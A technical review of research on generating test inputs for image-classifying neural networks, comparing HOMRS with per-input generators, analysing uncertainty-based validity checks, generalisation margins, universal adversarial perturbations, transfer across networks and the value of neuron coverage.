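Tambon and colleagues measure certainty with Monte Carlo dropout, the same method used to pick uncertain images for the subsets. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training so that the network relies less on any one of them. Monte Carlo dropout continues this after training, runs the network repeatedly on the same image and averages the outputs. Uncertainty is low if the network outputs "7" on every run and high if its outputs vary between 7 and 1. Certainty is defined as 1 minus uncertainty. They use repeated runs because the confidence from a single run can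 be misleadingly high.

An uncertainty profile gives, for each level t from 0 to 1, the percentage of images whose certainty is above t. If five images have certainties of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the profile is 80% at t = 0.5 and 40% at t = 0.85. Let u be the profile of the unchanged calibration images at level t, and l the profile of images so noisy that they mean almost nothing. The lower bound is

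C(t) = ½[(1 − t³)u + (1 + t³)l].

- At t = 0, C = ½(u + l), the plain average of the two profiles. This demands little, because nearly every image has a certainty above 0.
- At t = 1, C = ½(0 × u + 2 × l) = l, so the bound is the noise profile alone.

Between these points, the weight shifts gradually from the normal images to the noise. Suppose that 95% of normal images and 20% of noise images have a certainty above t = 0.9. The plain average would require 57.5% of the transformed images to exceed that certainty. Since t³ = 0.729, the bound requires only ½(0.271 × 95 + 1.729 × 20), or about 30%. Tambon and colleagues relaxed the requirement because a useful transformation should be allowed to make the network less certain than normal images do. They chose the power of 3 by trial and error.

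A transformation breaks the constraint if its profile falls below the bound. To check the bound itself, Tambon and colleagues plotted two more profiles. The profile for unrelated pictures, such as clothing and letters, lay below the bound, while the profile for adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to mislead the network, lay above it. They made the adversarial examples with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the network's error.

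On MNIST, the constraint removed three of the 30 random sets used as a baseline for HOMRS, and those three had the highest kill ratios. This is good evidence that a kill ratio means little without some check on the images, since a transformation can score well by making digits unlike the network's training data. No set broke the constraint on SVHN.

### Can a network judge its own tests?

The constraint relies on the network under test, so it can't detect confident mistakes. If a transformation turns digits into meaningless shapes that the network confidently reads as 8s, the transformation will have a high profile and pass. The constraint can't detect a changed label either. If a transformation turned every 6 into a clear 9, the network would confidently answer 9, and HOMRS would count those answers as failures. The narrow ranges, such as 10 degrees of rotation either way, prevent this particular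 case, but they come from the tester's judgement rather than the uncertainty profile.

The constraint can also reject fair tests. A digit that people read easily but the network finds confusing is exactly what a tester hopes to find, yet too many such digits will push a profile below the bound. The results for the rival generators suggest that this happens. Tambon and colleagues treated each generator as a transformation and plotted the profile of its images:

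| Generator | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | partly below the bound | above |
| DeepXplore | below | far below |
| DeepXplore guided by the autoencoder | largely below | far below |
| HOMRS | above | above |

Riccio and Tonella's assessors ranked DLFuzz's images very differently from the profile. On MNIST, where DLFuzz's profile fell partly below the bound, they judged all of its digits valid, and 99% kept their label. On SVHN, where its profile passed, only half the valid images kept their label. The two studies used different networks and source images, but the mismatch suggests that the profile measures something other than what people mean by a fair test. Tambon and colleagues attribute DLFuzz's better profile on SVHN to the larger network's greater robustness, so the profile result depends on the network as well as the images.

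The comparison probably favours HOMRS as well. The other tools mainly save images on which the network failed, and a network tends to have low confidence near the point where its classification changes. The HOMRS profiles also include the many follow-up inputs whose classification did not change.

Tambon and colleagues defend using the network's own uncertainty to check test inputs by pointing to the faults of the alternatives. People can be fooled and cannot check images at scale, pixel distance ignores what the network has learned, and an autoencoder adds errors of its own. When they ran the autoencoder check on adversarial examples made from MNIST digits, it rejected over 90% of them, about the same share as for unrelated pictures. They take this as a sign that the network's uncertainty is the better check. If the digits are still readable, the result shows that the autoencoder check is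 too strict about noise, which fits the 59 readable DLFuzz digits that it rejected in the human study. But the result doesn't show that the network's uncertainty is a reliable check.

Tambon and colleagues also argue that a test is relevant only if its images resemble something the network has learned to recognise. This is a reasonable way to filter out transformations that produce noise, but it does not show that the expected answer is still correct. They acknowledge that the method, particularly how it sets the bound, needs further proof. It also requires a network trained with dropout, which they consider a minor limitation.

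The paper reports no human check of the transformed images. Such a check would be small, because each HOMRS set has only five transformations. Sixty failures from each transformation would make 300 images, less than a third of the 1,080 that Riccio and Tonella's assessors judged.

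## Do learned transformations work on inputs they were not learned from?

Checking 300 images by hand is worthwhile only if the five transformations keep exposing failures on held-out images. Tambon and colleagues tested this by applying their finished sets of transformations to the standard MNIST and SVHN test images, which the search had not used.

### HOMRS on held-out images

They tested LeNet-5, which was 98.97% accurate on the MNIST test images, and VGG, which was 96.08% accurate on the SVHN test images. For each network and each coverage measure, they ran HOMRS ten times and kept the most balanced set from each Pareto front. They compared these sets with the 30 random sets on SVHN and with 27 on MNIST, where the uncertainty constraint had removed three. The table gives average kill ratios.

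| Images | How the sets were chosen | Calibration images | Held-out test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HOMRS with neuron coverage | 76.35% | 78.25% |
| MNIST | HOMRS with surprise coverage | 65.46% | 67.45% |
| MNIST | at random | 20.55% | 21.75% |
| SVHN | HOMRS with neuron coverage | 43.46% | 41.25% |
| SVHN | HOMRS with surprise coverage | 39.11% | 37.36% |
| SVHN | at random | 18.47% | 17.92% |

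(The paper gives the held-out results of the random sets as counts: 2,175 of the 10,000 MNIST test images and 4,665 of the 26,032 in SVHN.)

On new images, the kill ratio rose by about two points on MNIST and fell by about two on SVHN. It would have dropped sharply if the search had overfitted to the calibration images. The random sets were not chosen for their results on those images, so any change in their ratio must come from a difference between the two collections of images. Their ratio rose by 1.2 points on MNIST and fell by 0.6 on SVHN. With neuron coverage as a goal, the selection could therefore account for about 1.7 points of the SVHN drop. The MNIST figure is less certain because the average on test images may include the three discarded sets, which had high kill ratios.

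Tambon and colleagues' study of HOMRS's settings supports the same conclusion. They tried 27 combinations on MNIST and found little difference between calibration and test results for any of them. The chosen sets also satisfied the uncertainty constraint on the test images. Neuron coverage rose slightly on both datasets, but this is weak evidence about the transformations because coverage also depends on how many images a tester runs.

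Several of the printed standard deviations can't be right. The duplication in the MNIST results extends to the test images, and the table that compares calibration and test results for SVHN also repeats the same values for the sets chosen with surprise coverage. For the kill ratio in one of those SVHN rows, an earlier table gives a standard deviation of 5.6 points instead of 3.6. The random sets' kill ratio doesn't depend on a coverage measure, and its MNIST average is 20.55% under both measures, but its standard deviation is 12.6 points in one row and 6.8 in the other. The averages may still be correct, but how much the surprise-coverage results varied on held-out images is unknown.

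Tambon and colleagues also ran a statistical test that uses only the order of the kill ratios, so the advantage over random sets doesn't depend on those figures. With neuron coverage as a goal, every HOMRS set beat every random set on the calibration images. If ten sets were no better than the other 27, the probability that they would take the top ten places is 1 in 348,330,136 (the number of ways to choose ten places out of 37), or 2.87 × 10⁻⁹. This is the p-value the paper gives for MNIST. Its p-value for SVHN, 1.18 × 10⁻⁹, is the corresponding probability for ten sets against 30.

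All ten runs used the same network, so they show how much the result depends on chance in the search but not how much it depends on the network.

### How far can luck raise a calibration score?

The small gap between calibration and held-out results is what probability theory predicts for a set this simple. The possible error follows in three steps:

1. Take one candidate set, fixed before anyone looks at the images. Let p be its true kill ratio over all possible images of this kind, and let p̂ be the ratio on n calibration images. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, states that the chance of p̂ differing from p by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²).
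2. With H candidates, the chance that at least one of them is off by more than ε is at most the sum of their separate chances, 2He^(−2nε²).
3. Set this equal to 0.05 and solve for ε.

The result is

ε = √(ln(2H ÷ 0.05) ÷ (2n)).

With 95% confidence, all H measured ratios lie within ε of their true values, so the bound holds for whichever one the tester picks, including the highest. The table gives ε in percentage points. The pool of 1,296 contains the configurations in TESTNAV, the search for strengths that apply to a whole dataset, and the pool of 216,000 is the earlier grid of three-step compositions.

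| Candidates | Number (H) | 10,000 images | 1,000 images | 164 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set, fixed in advance | 1 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 10.6 |
| Single configurations | 1,296 | 2.3 | 7.4 | 18.2 |
| Sets of five from 1,296 | 3 × 10¹³ | 4.2 | 13.2 | 32.5 |
| Sets of five from 216,000 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 5.5 | 17.4 | 42.9 |

The number of images affects the margin more than the number of candidates, H, which enters only through a logarithm. Moving from single configurations to sets of five multiplies H by 23 billion, but at 10,000 images the margin grows only from 2.3 to 4.2 points. To halve the margin, a tester needs four times as many images.

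These margins are worst cases, but chance alone can make a measured failure rate wrong by a substantial fraction of the margin. Suppose all 1,296 configurations had a true failure rate of 30% and their results were independent. The highest measured rate would typically be about 42% on 164 inputs and about 31.5% on 10,000.

Arif and colleagues report no held-out split for TESTNAV, so the Pareto fronts they treat as ground truth are established only for the inputs they used. This probably matters little for the 10,000 photographs of Tiny-ImageNet. But each measured accuracy could be off by up to 7.4 points for the 1,000 question pairs, and by up to 18.2 points for the 164 programming problems of HumanEval. Accuracy loss is the difference between two measured rates, so its margin is twice as wide, or about 36 points for HumanEval. The model solves only 23.2% of the original HumanEval problems,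 so no configuration can lower its accuracy by more than 23.2 points, and the margin is too wide to guarantee which configurations lower it most.

The calculation depends on five assumptions:

- The tester fixes the pool of candidates in advance. H must count every set that the search could have returned, not only those it tried, because earlier results determine which sets it tries next. HOMRS searches continuous ranges, so its H is infinite, and this guarantee, like the greedy one, needs a fixed grid of strengths.
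- The images are independent. Neighbouring frames of a video are almost copies of one another, so 10,000 frames may carry no more information than a few hundred separate photographs.
- Future images come from the same distribution as the calibration images.
- The network has not trained on the calibration images. Otherwise it may handle them better than new ones.
- The score is an average of separate results for each image. The kill ratio and accuracy are, but Kernel Inception Distance, one of TESTNAV's fidelity measures, compares whole collections of images, so the formula doesn't cover it.

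A high score on a small calibration set can mean very little. The earlier version of HOMRS searched on subsets of 100 images, where the margin for sets of five from the grid of 216,000 is 55 points. After such a search, a tester has to measure the final set again on more images. The held-out test is far more precise because it involves only ten finished sets for each network and coverage goal. With H = 10, the margin is 1.7 points on the MNIST test images and 1.1 on the SVHN test images.

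### One pattern of pixels for every image

HOMRS has at most 30 strength values to set. A universal perturbation, which adds one fixed pattern to every image, has a separate value for each colour of each pixel. It has far more room to fit the accidents of its calibration images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a pattern v that meets two conditions:

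- The size of v is at most ξ, a limit small enough to make the pattern almost invisible.
- P(x + v) ≠ P(x) for at least a chosen share of images x, where P is the network's answer.

That share is the kill ratio of a set with only one transformation, although the paper calls it the fooling ratio. The algorithm starts with v = 0 and builds up the pattern:

1. Take the next calibration image x. If the network's answer for x + v already differs from its answer for x, go on to the next image.
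2. If not, find the smallest extra change that would push x + v over the border into another class. This is a per-input search.
3. Add the extra change to v. If v is now too large, replace it with the nearest pattern within the limit. When the limit is 10 for each pixel value, a value of 8 that should grow by 5 stops at 10.
4. After each pass through the images, measure the fooling ratio. Stop if it has reached the target, and otherwise make another pass.

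Several passes may be necessary because a change that works on one image can undo the effect on an earlier one.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the algorithm on six networks that sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The calibration set had 10,000 images, about ten per class, and the held-out set had 50,000. They used two limits. One capped the change to any single pixel value at 10, on a scale that runs to 255. The other capped the total change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, at 2,000. The same calculation on the pixel values of a typical image gives about 50,000.

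| Network | Pixel limit: calibration | Pixel limit: held-out | Total limit: calibration | Total limit: held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.1% | 93.3% | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| VGG-F | 93.8% | 93.7% | 85.9% | 87.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.5% | 78.3% | 90.7% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 86.9% | 84.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8% | 78.9% | 82.9% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4% | 84.0% | 89.7% | 88.5% |

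The largest drop on held-out images was 2.4 points. The calibration images came from ImageNet's training set and the held-out images from its validation set, so the patterns also worked on photographs outside the training set.

The formula for ε can't explain this result. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Even if each value could change only by a whole number from −10 to 10, there would be 21 to the power of 150,528 possible patterns. With 10,000 images, ε is then more than 400 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. The formula gives only an upper limit, so a pattern can still work on new images, but the explanation must then lie in the network.

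Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the pattern for GoogLeNet made the network assign images from most classes to a few dominant labels. They suggest that these labels occupy large regions in the space of all images. If so, many images have the same neighbouring class in roughly the same direction, and a change in that direction moves most of them across the boundary, whether or not they were in the calibration set. There are also many such directions. When the researchers shuffled the calibration images and reran the algorithm, they obtained patterns that were almost unrelated to one another but still worked.

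These patterns work much better when they are learned from more calibration images. With only 500 images, fewer than one per class, the pattern for GoogLeNet changed the answer on just over 30% of the held-out images, compared with 78.9% for 10,000. That a pattern learned from so few images works at all on classes not among them supports the idea of shared directions. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a later method that needs fewer images and still achieved relatively high fooling rates. It calculates how a layer of the network responds to small changes in the input and uses the directions of strongest response.

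### Other networks

A developer who retrains or replaces a network would like to keep the same tests. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied each of their six patterns to the other five networks, using the pixel limit.

| Network used to compute the pattern | Fooling ratio on that network | Average on the other five | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 49.9% | 39.9% | 74.0% |
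| VGG-F | 93.7% | 50.4% | 42.1% | 71.8% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 62.4% | 55.8% | 73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 61.3% | 53.6% | 73.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 42.9% | 39.2% | 46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 47.1% | 45.5% | 50.5% |

On average, a pattern changed the answer on about half of the images when tested on a network it was not learned from. This drop is much larger than the roughly two points lost on new images with the same network. Patterns transferred best between networks of similar design, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19, where the share of changed answers fell by only about five points. A high score on one network didn't predict good transfer. When each pattern was tested on its own network, CaffeNet's was among the strongest, but on VGG-19 its share was 33 points lower than that of the VGG-16 pattern.

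All of these networks date from 2015 or earlier. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, tried the idea on a vision transformer, a newer design that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another. They searched with a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients. Each candidate is a complete pattern, and its score is

score = misclassification rate − λ × max(0, size of the pattern − ε),

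where ε is here a limit on size, and λ sets the penalty for exceeding it. The limit shrinks from 85 to 35 during the search, so early candidates can be strong and visible while later ones have to be fainter. Each candidate faces a batch of 64 images. To keep the pattern from fitting one batch too closely, the program switches to a new batch every four generations. Switching every generation made the scores too erratic for steady progress. Over 64 generations, this comes to 16 batches, or 1,024 images.

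Wang and colleagues computed the pattern on GoogLeNet alone and then applied it to two other networks:

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 40.6% | 29.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 30.9% | 45.2 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 81.1% | 58.2% | 22.9 |

The pattern reduced accuracy more on ResNet-50 than on the network used to produce it, and it still reduced the transformer's accuracy by more than a quarter. These figures aren't comparable with the fooling ratios from 2016, because a drop in accuracy is a net figure and can understate how many answers changed. Wang and colleagues also don't state which images they used to measure accuracy. The results are therefore good evidence that the pattern transfers between networks, but not that it works on held-out images.

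There is less evidence for transformations such as rotation and blur. Tambon and colleagues chose separate sets of transformations for LeNet-5 and VGG, and report no test of one network's set on the other. They call for further validation on other kinds of transformation and other network architectures, and planned to try more complex models and datasets.

The same team later studied reuse across networks, but with finished test images instead of transformations. *GIST* (Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol, 2023) starts with several reference networks trained for the same task, each with an already generated test set. Someone testing a new network then wants to know which of these test sets would provide most of the benefit of generating a new one.

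The tester first chooses a property to preserve, such as the types of fault that the tests expose. If a fresh test set would reveal ten types of fault in the new network and an old set reveals seven of those ten, the old set recovers 70% of the property. The difficulty is that the tester can't calculate this percentage without generating the fresh set, which is the work that GIST is meant to avoid. GIST therefore relies on a proxy, a quantity that the tester can measure without the fresh set. The proxies in the study measure how similar two networks are, either in their internal responses or in their answers. The method has an offline phase, which the tester runs once for each generator:

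1. Pick one reference network and treat it as if it were new. Its own test set plays the part of the fresh one.
2. For each of the other reference networks, calculate how much of the property its test set recovers, and how similar that network is to the one from step 1.
3. Check whether more similar networks tend to recover more of the property.
4. Repeat with each reference network in turn, and accept the proxy if the correlation is strong enough for a sufficient number of them.

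In the online phase, the tester measures the similarity between the new network and each reference network and uses this proxy to choose which test sets to reuse. In the simplest case, these are the test sets of the closest network. Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol tested GIST on CIFAR-10 photographs and on film reviews. They conclude that it can select effective test sets and scales better than generating new ones for every network.

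GIST checks transfer separately for each generator and property, which fits the uneven results for universal perturbations. A tester could try the same procedure on reusable sets of transformations, using the kill ratio as the property, but GIST doesn't show whether that would work. A test image that fools one network may sit close to a decision boundary that similar networks share, whereas a rotation has to work across many images.

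### Other data and other transformations

Tambon and colleagues took their held-out images from the same collection as the calibration images, and they didn't test the transformation sets chosen for handwritten digits on house numbers. If only a small share of future images is different, the overall kill ratio can change only a little. Suppose a set changes the answer on 78% of ordinary digits, and 10% of the images in use come from a new kind of scanner. If the set never changes the answer on those, the overall kill ratio falls to 0.9 × 78%, or about 70%. If it always does, the ratio rises to about 80%. If all the images are of a new kind, the ratio could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

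In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) moved their tests from recorded images to a simulator and then to a real robot. Their network steers a small wheeled robot around a taped track using a front camera. Each test is a pattern of up to ten circles of random noise, each 3 to 10 pixels in radius, at fixed positions in the image. They searched for patterns that change the steering a lot while altering few pixels.

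To choose calibration images, the researchers grouped 16,048 recorded frames by appearance and by the robot's movement, then took one frame from each of 51 groups. They compared patterns found on a single frame with patterns found on all 51. In a third version, the search also favoured the parts of the image that most influenced the network's steering across the 51 frames. They ran each search 30 times and tried the resulting patterns in a simulator, where a test succeeds if the robot leaves the track.

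| Search | Median share of patterns that succeed |
|---|---|
| One frame | 50.0% |
| 51 frames, unguided baseline | 53.9% |
| 51 frames | 57.5% |
| 51 frames, favouring influential parts | 70.0% |

After Sohail and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, favouring influential parts gave a statistically significant improvement, but using 51 frames instead of one did not. So the study doesn't establish that more calibration images help on their own. Patterns found on a single frame still worked half the time, perhaps because the tape appears in much the same part of the picture throughout a lap.

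Sohail and colleagues then tried 60 of the patterns from the guided search on the real robot, half of which had succeeded in simulation. They ran each pattern once on the robot and compared the outcome with two simulator runs, which gives 120 comparisons:

| | Real robot left the track | Real robot stayed on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated robot stayed on | 28 | 31 |

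When a pattern succeeded in simulation, it also succeeded on the real robot in 95% of the comparisons. A high baseline makes this less impressive, since 43 of the 60 patterns drove the real robot off the track and always predicting success would have been right 72% of the time. The simulator also missed a third of the real robot's failures. The real track had tighter turns, which left the robot less room to recover. The patterns clearly still worked in new surroundings, but they came from one network on one robot, and how often they worked depended on the track.

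A network that handles every rotation and blur in a reusable set of transformations may still fail on foggy images. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) studied a closely related problem in training in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. Developers often train a network on transformed copies of its images, called augmentations, to make it more robust. They then test it on a standard list of corruptions, such as noise, blur and artificial weather, which they leave out of the training to keep the test fair.

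Mintun and colleagues suspected that leaving the test corruptions out of training was not enough to make them unfamiliar to a network. In a small experiment, they tested networks on motion blur, which none had seen in training. Networks trained with geometric augmentations, such as shifts, did much better than a network without them, while augmentations that changed only colours brought no gain. The training method overlaid several shifted copies of an image, producing a result that looks much like blur.

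To measure such likeness, they describe each transformation t by its average effect on a network's internal response:

f(t) = average over images x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)],

where h(x) is the list of outputs from the last hidden layer of a network trained without the transformations under study. Two transformations are alike if their values of f are close together, even if they work in different ways. For example, one augmentation that inverts bright pixels is close to a corruption that scatters random bright and dark ones. The distance from a whole training scheme to a corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average f to that of the nearest augmentation among 100,000 random samples from the scheme.

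They use the nearest sample because a network can learn from rare examples. When they trained networks on a mixture of noise and blur, errors on noisy images stayed low until the mixture contained almost no noise.

Mintun and colleagues then built 512 training schemes, one for each combination of nine basic augmentations, and tested the resulting networks on 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10 photographs. For 12 of the 15, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 (1 would mean the two always rise together). They also found that established training methods did significantly worse on new corruptions chosen to be unlike the standard ones. Some still beat ordinary training, so part of their gain was general.

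These results concern training rather than reusable test sets, but they still give a tester reason to be careful with a low kill ratio. If the developer trained the network on rotated and blurred digits, a test set of rotations and blurs will probably find few failures, even if the network remains weak against other kinds of change. The tester could calculate f for each transformation in the set and for the distortions expected in use, then look for distortions with no transformation nearby. However, distance predicted error poorly for brightness, possibly because brightness already varies so much between photographs.

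## Which approach finds more failures for the same computation?

A learned set that works on new images saves computation only if it finds enough failures to make up for the time spent learning it. Tambon and colleagues compared HOMRS with three per-input generators, DLFuzz, DeepXplore and DistAware, on the same 500 randomly chosen source images. DistAware is their name for the version of DeepXplore that Dola and colleagues guide with an autoencoder. Each generator ran with its default settings until it had processed every image. The HOMRS figures are averages over the sets of five transformations from the held-out test.

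| Method | MNIST: failures | MNIST: neuron coverage | SVHN: failures | SVHN: neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOMRS, source images that fail | 399 | 79.9% | 210 | 68.4% |
| HOMRS, all failing follow-up inputs | 825 | 79.9% | 391 | 68.4% |
| DLFuzz | 134 | 76.1% | 1,272 | 67.1% |
| DeepXplore | 129 | 75.4% | 291 | 61.6% |
| DistAware | 94 | 74.6% | 169 | 60.3% |

HOMRS has two rows because an image that fails under three of the five transformations counts once in the first row and three times in the second. On MNIST, HOMRS found more failures than DLFuzz by either count. It changed the network's answer on 399 source images, while DLFuzz's 134 failures came from at most 134.

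On SVHN, HOMRS's rank probably depends on whether one counts failures or the images that produced them. Tambon and colleagues rank it second, which is correct for total failures, since DLFuzz found 1,272, HOMRS 391 and DeepXplore 291. But HOMRS succeeded on only 210 images. DeepXplore stops searching from an image after the first failure, so its failures probably came from 291 images. DLFuzz started from 500 images, so some must have produced several failures, but it probably succeeded on more than 210, since otherwise it would have averaged over six failures per successful image. HOMRS was therefore probably third by number of images. Tambon and colleagues suggest that the narrow ranges of its transformations and the larger network's greater robustness to changes such as rotation limited HOMRS on SVHN.

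The same choice reverses a ranking in Mzoughi and colleagues' comparison of generators. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the fuzzing tool DeepHunter found a failure for 72.0% of the source images, but only 6.0% of the images it generated failed. For Sinvad, the figures were 52.3% and 80.2%. Most researchers report only one kind of count. In Guo and colleagues' survey of coverage-guided testing, 36 studies report the number or share of generated inputs, usually those that expose errors, and three report the number of source inputs that led to an error.

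The table also has no row for random transformations. At the rates they reached on the full test sets, five random chains would change the answer on about 109 of 500 MNIST images and 90 of 500 SVHN images. On MNIST, they would do about as well as the three generators, without any search. HOMRS leads on MNIST partly because its rivals found few failures.

### When does learning a set pay off?

Tambon and colleagues timed HOMRS against DLFuzz alone, and only on SVHN, where DLFuzz had found more failures. On the same computer, HOMRS took about 18,000 seconds (5 hours) to learn a set, averaged over ten runs. DLFuzz took about 60,000 seconds (nearly 17 hours) to process the 500 images, averaged over four runs. If DLFuzz's time grows in proportion to the number of images, the break-even point is

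60,000 ÷ 500 = 120 seconds per image
18,000 ÷ 120 = 150 images.

The calculation ignores the time HOMRS needs to apply a finished set, which is a few seconds for several thousand images.

The two methods take equally long at 150 images, but DLFuzz finds more failures per image. It found about 1,100 failures in the timed runs, or 2.2 per image, while HOMRS found 391 from 500 images, or 0.78 per image. The table shows how many images HOMRS needs to find as many failures as DLFuzz can in 18,000 seconds.

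| Quantity to match | DLFuzz in 18,000 seconds | Images HOMRS needs |
|---|---|---|
| Images tested | 150 | 150 |
| Source images that fail | at most 150 | at most 357 |
| Total failures | 330 | about 420 |

With 500 images, HOMRS is only slightly ahead. It took 46 seconds of computation per failure, and DLFuzz took 55. The gap widens with more images, because DLFuzz's computation time per failure stays the same while HOMRS's 18,000 seconds are divided among more failures.

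Much of the 120 seconds DLFuzz takes per image is probably overhead in the program. Its shortest searches need no more computation than applying five transformations, though longer ones need more. Zhang and Sui made a similar fuzzer about 35 times faster on CIFAR100 by batching it. The same speedup for DLFuzz would raise the break-even point from 150 images to about 5,200.

Other generators give very different answers too. Mzoughi and colleagues timed several on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are the same size as SVHN's, using a VGG network. Dividing HOMRS's 18,000 seconds by their times gives a rough idea of the range:

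| Generator | Seconds per image | Break-even number of images |
|---|---|---|
| Sinvad | 87.0 | about 210 |
| DeepHunter | 46.3 | about 390 |
| DeepFault | 0.97 | about 18,500 |

DeepFault changes pixels to activate the neurons most associated with the network's past mistakes. It found a failure for 90% of the CIFAR-10 images but only 1% of the MNIST digits. Its times were measured on a different graphics processor and, like AdvGAN's, may include start-up time. Even so, the figure of 150 clearly depends on DLFuzz being slow.

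The timing study has other gaps:

- Tambon and colleagues had to update DLFuzz's code for a newer software library. The updated version found about 1,100 failures instead of 1,272, which they attribute to randomness and differences between library versions.
- They used one computer with a graphics processor, which favours HOMRS because it can run whole batches of images. The ratio could differ on other hardware.
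- The 18,000 seconds leave out the experiments that set the ranges of the transformations and the mutation rates.
- The failures are of different kinds. DLFuzz finds pixel patterns that mislead the network, and HOMRS finds combinations of changes such as rotation and blur. For a developer worried about crooked scans, 1,272 failures of the first kind may be worth less than 391 of the second.

After the network is retrained, DLFuzz also has to search again and HOMRS has to learn its set of transformations again, so the break-even point is 150 images per version of the network. A team that retrains every week and tests each version on 100 images would never reach it, unless the previous week's set still worked. Tambon and colleagues did not test whether a set still works after retraining.

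### The full test sets

On the full test sets, HOMRS changed the network's answer on 7,825 of 10,000 MNIST images and 10,738 of 26,032 SVHN images. Tambon and colleagues compare these figures with the rival methods' results on 500 images and conclude that HOMRS is better on every measure "at no extra cost". But HOMRS had 20 times as many source images on MNIST and 52 times as many on SVHN.

If DLFuzz kept finding failures at the same rate, it would find about 2,700 on the full MNIST test set, still far fewer than HOMRS. On SVHN it would find about 66,000, more than three times HOMRS's total of 20,355. But at 120 seconds per image, the SVHN search would take 36 days. In the 5 hours that HOMRS needs to learn a set, DLFuzz would find about 330 failures.

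On SVHN, DLFuzz finds more failures when the number of images is fixed and time is unlimited, but HOMRS finds more when time is fixed and images are plentiful.

### Is neuron coverage a sound yardstick?

HOMRS also reached the highest neuron coverage on both datasets, 3.8 points above DLFuzz on MNIST and 1.3 points above it on SVHN. This would count in its favour if tests with higher coverage exposed more faults, but the original case for coverage did not establish that. Pei and colleagues showed that neuron coverage distinguishes between test sets better than code coverage does. Even all 10,000 MNIST test images activated only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in their three networks.

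The HOMRS results suggest that coverage is a poor guide to how many failures a set of tests will find. On the full test sets, the coverage of the random and chosen chains of transformations differed by at most 1.4 points, but the chosen chains changed the network's answer on 3.6 times as many MNIST images and 2.3 times as many SVHN images.

Tambon and colleagues cite *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, by Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), for its findings that plain coverage does not correlate with a test suite's effectiveness and that pursuing it tends to produce less natural images. They still justify coverage as a goal by assuming that higher coverage helps to detect faults. They argue that the kill ratio, the similarity goal and the uncertainty constraint make up for coverage's limits.

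The doubts began earlier, with *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues ran a larger test in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (2023) to see whether sets of ordinary test images with higher coverage contain more faults. A network may misclassify 50 images for one reason, so they grouped similar misclassified images into clusters and counted each cluster as one fault. To check the clusters, they retrained two networks on 85% of the images in a cluster. The retrained networks classified about two-thirds of that cluster's remaining images correctly, while one of them classified only 28% of the images in other clusters correctly.

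They drew 60 random sets of images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000, and computed the rank correlation between coverage and the number of faults. Six network-dataset pairs, seven coverage measures and five set sizes gave 210 correlations. Only 18 were positive and statistically significant, two of them for plain neuron coverage. Chance alone would produce about five, so any relation is weak.

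A measure that ignores the network did much better. Geometric diversity describes each image by a list of features from an existing image network, puts the lists in the rows of a matrix V, and computes

G = det(V · Vᵀ),

the squared volume that the rows span. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1. Two nearly identical ones, with features (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), have a diversity of 0.01. This measure correlated positively and significantly with the number of faults in all 30 combinations of network, dataset and size.

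These results are for unchanged test images. Aghababaeyan and colleagues note that earlier studies found a positive correlation between coverage and errors when the test sets included adversarial examples. This is the best evidence for coverage, and transformed images are more like adversarial examples than unchanged images are. But strong changes to an image can both activate unusual neurons and cause errors, so the correlation doesn't show that seeking coverage is a good way to find errors.

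### Coverage as a guide to configurations

Arif and colleagues tested coverage as a guide for the search when they evaluated TESTNAV in 2026. On Tiny-ImageNet, they replaced TESTNAV's two goals, accuracy loss and fidelity, with a single measure of how the network responds to the changed images. They tried seven measures: four kinds of coverage, two kinds of surprise and one based on the network's confidence. They then compared how much of the true Pareto front each search eventually found.

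The most successful metric was k-multisection neuron coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) explains that this metric divides the range between each neuron's lowest and highest outputs on the training data into k equal sections, then measures the share of sections that the tests reach. If a neuron's training outputs run from 0 to 1 and k is 4, test outputs of 0.1 and 0.9 cover two of its four sections. Plain coverage would record only that the neuron had exceeded the threshold.

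| Search guided by | Front found, structural similarity | Front found, KID |
|---|---|---|
| TESTNAV's two goals | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| k-multisection neuron coverage | 90.0% | 99.3% |

Under structural similarity, the coverage search ended 9% lower. The worst measure, which counts how many neurons have been among the most active in their layer, found 49.6%. Under KID, k-multisection coverage matched TESTNAV, which contradicts the paper's statement that no such measure matches it.

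The test is lenient. Each search could propose 6,480 configurations, five times the 1,296 that exist, although repeats took no extra computation. Running all 1,296 would find the whole front, so the final percentages show whether a search eventually found it, not whether it saved any computation.

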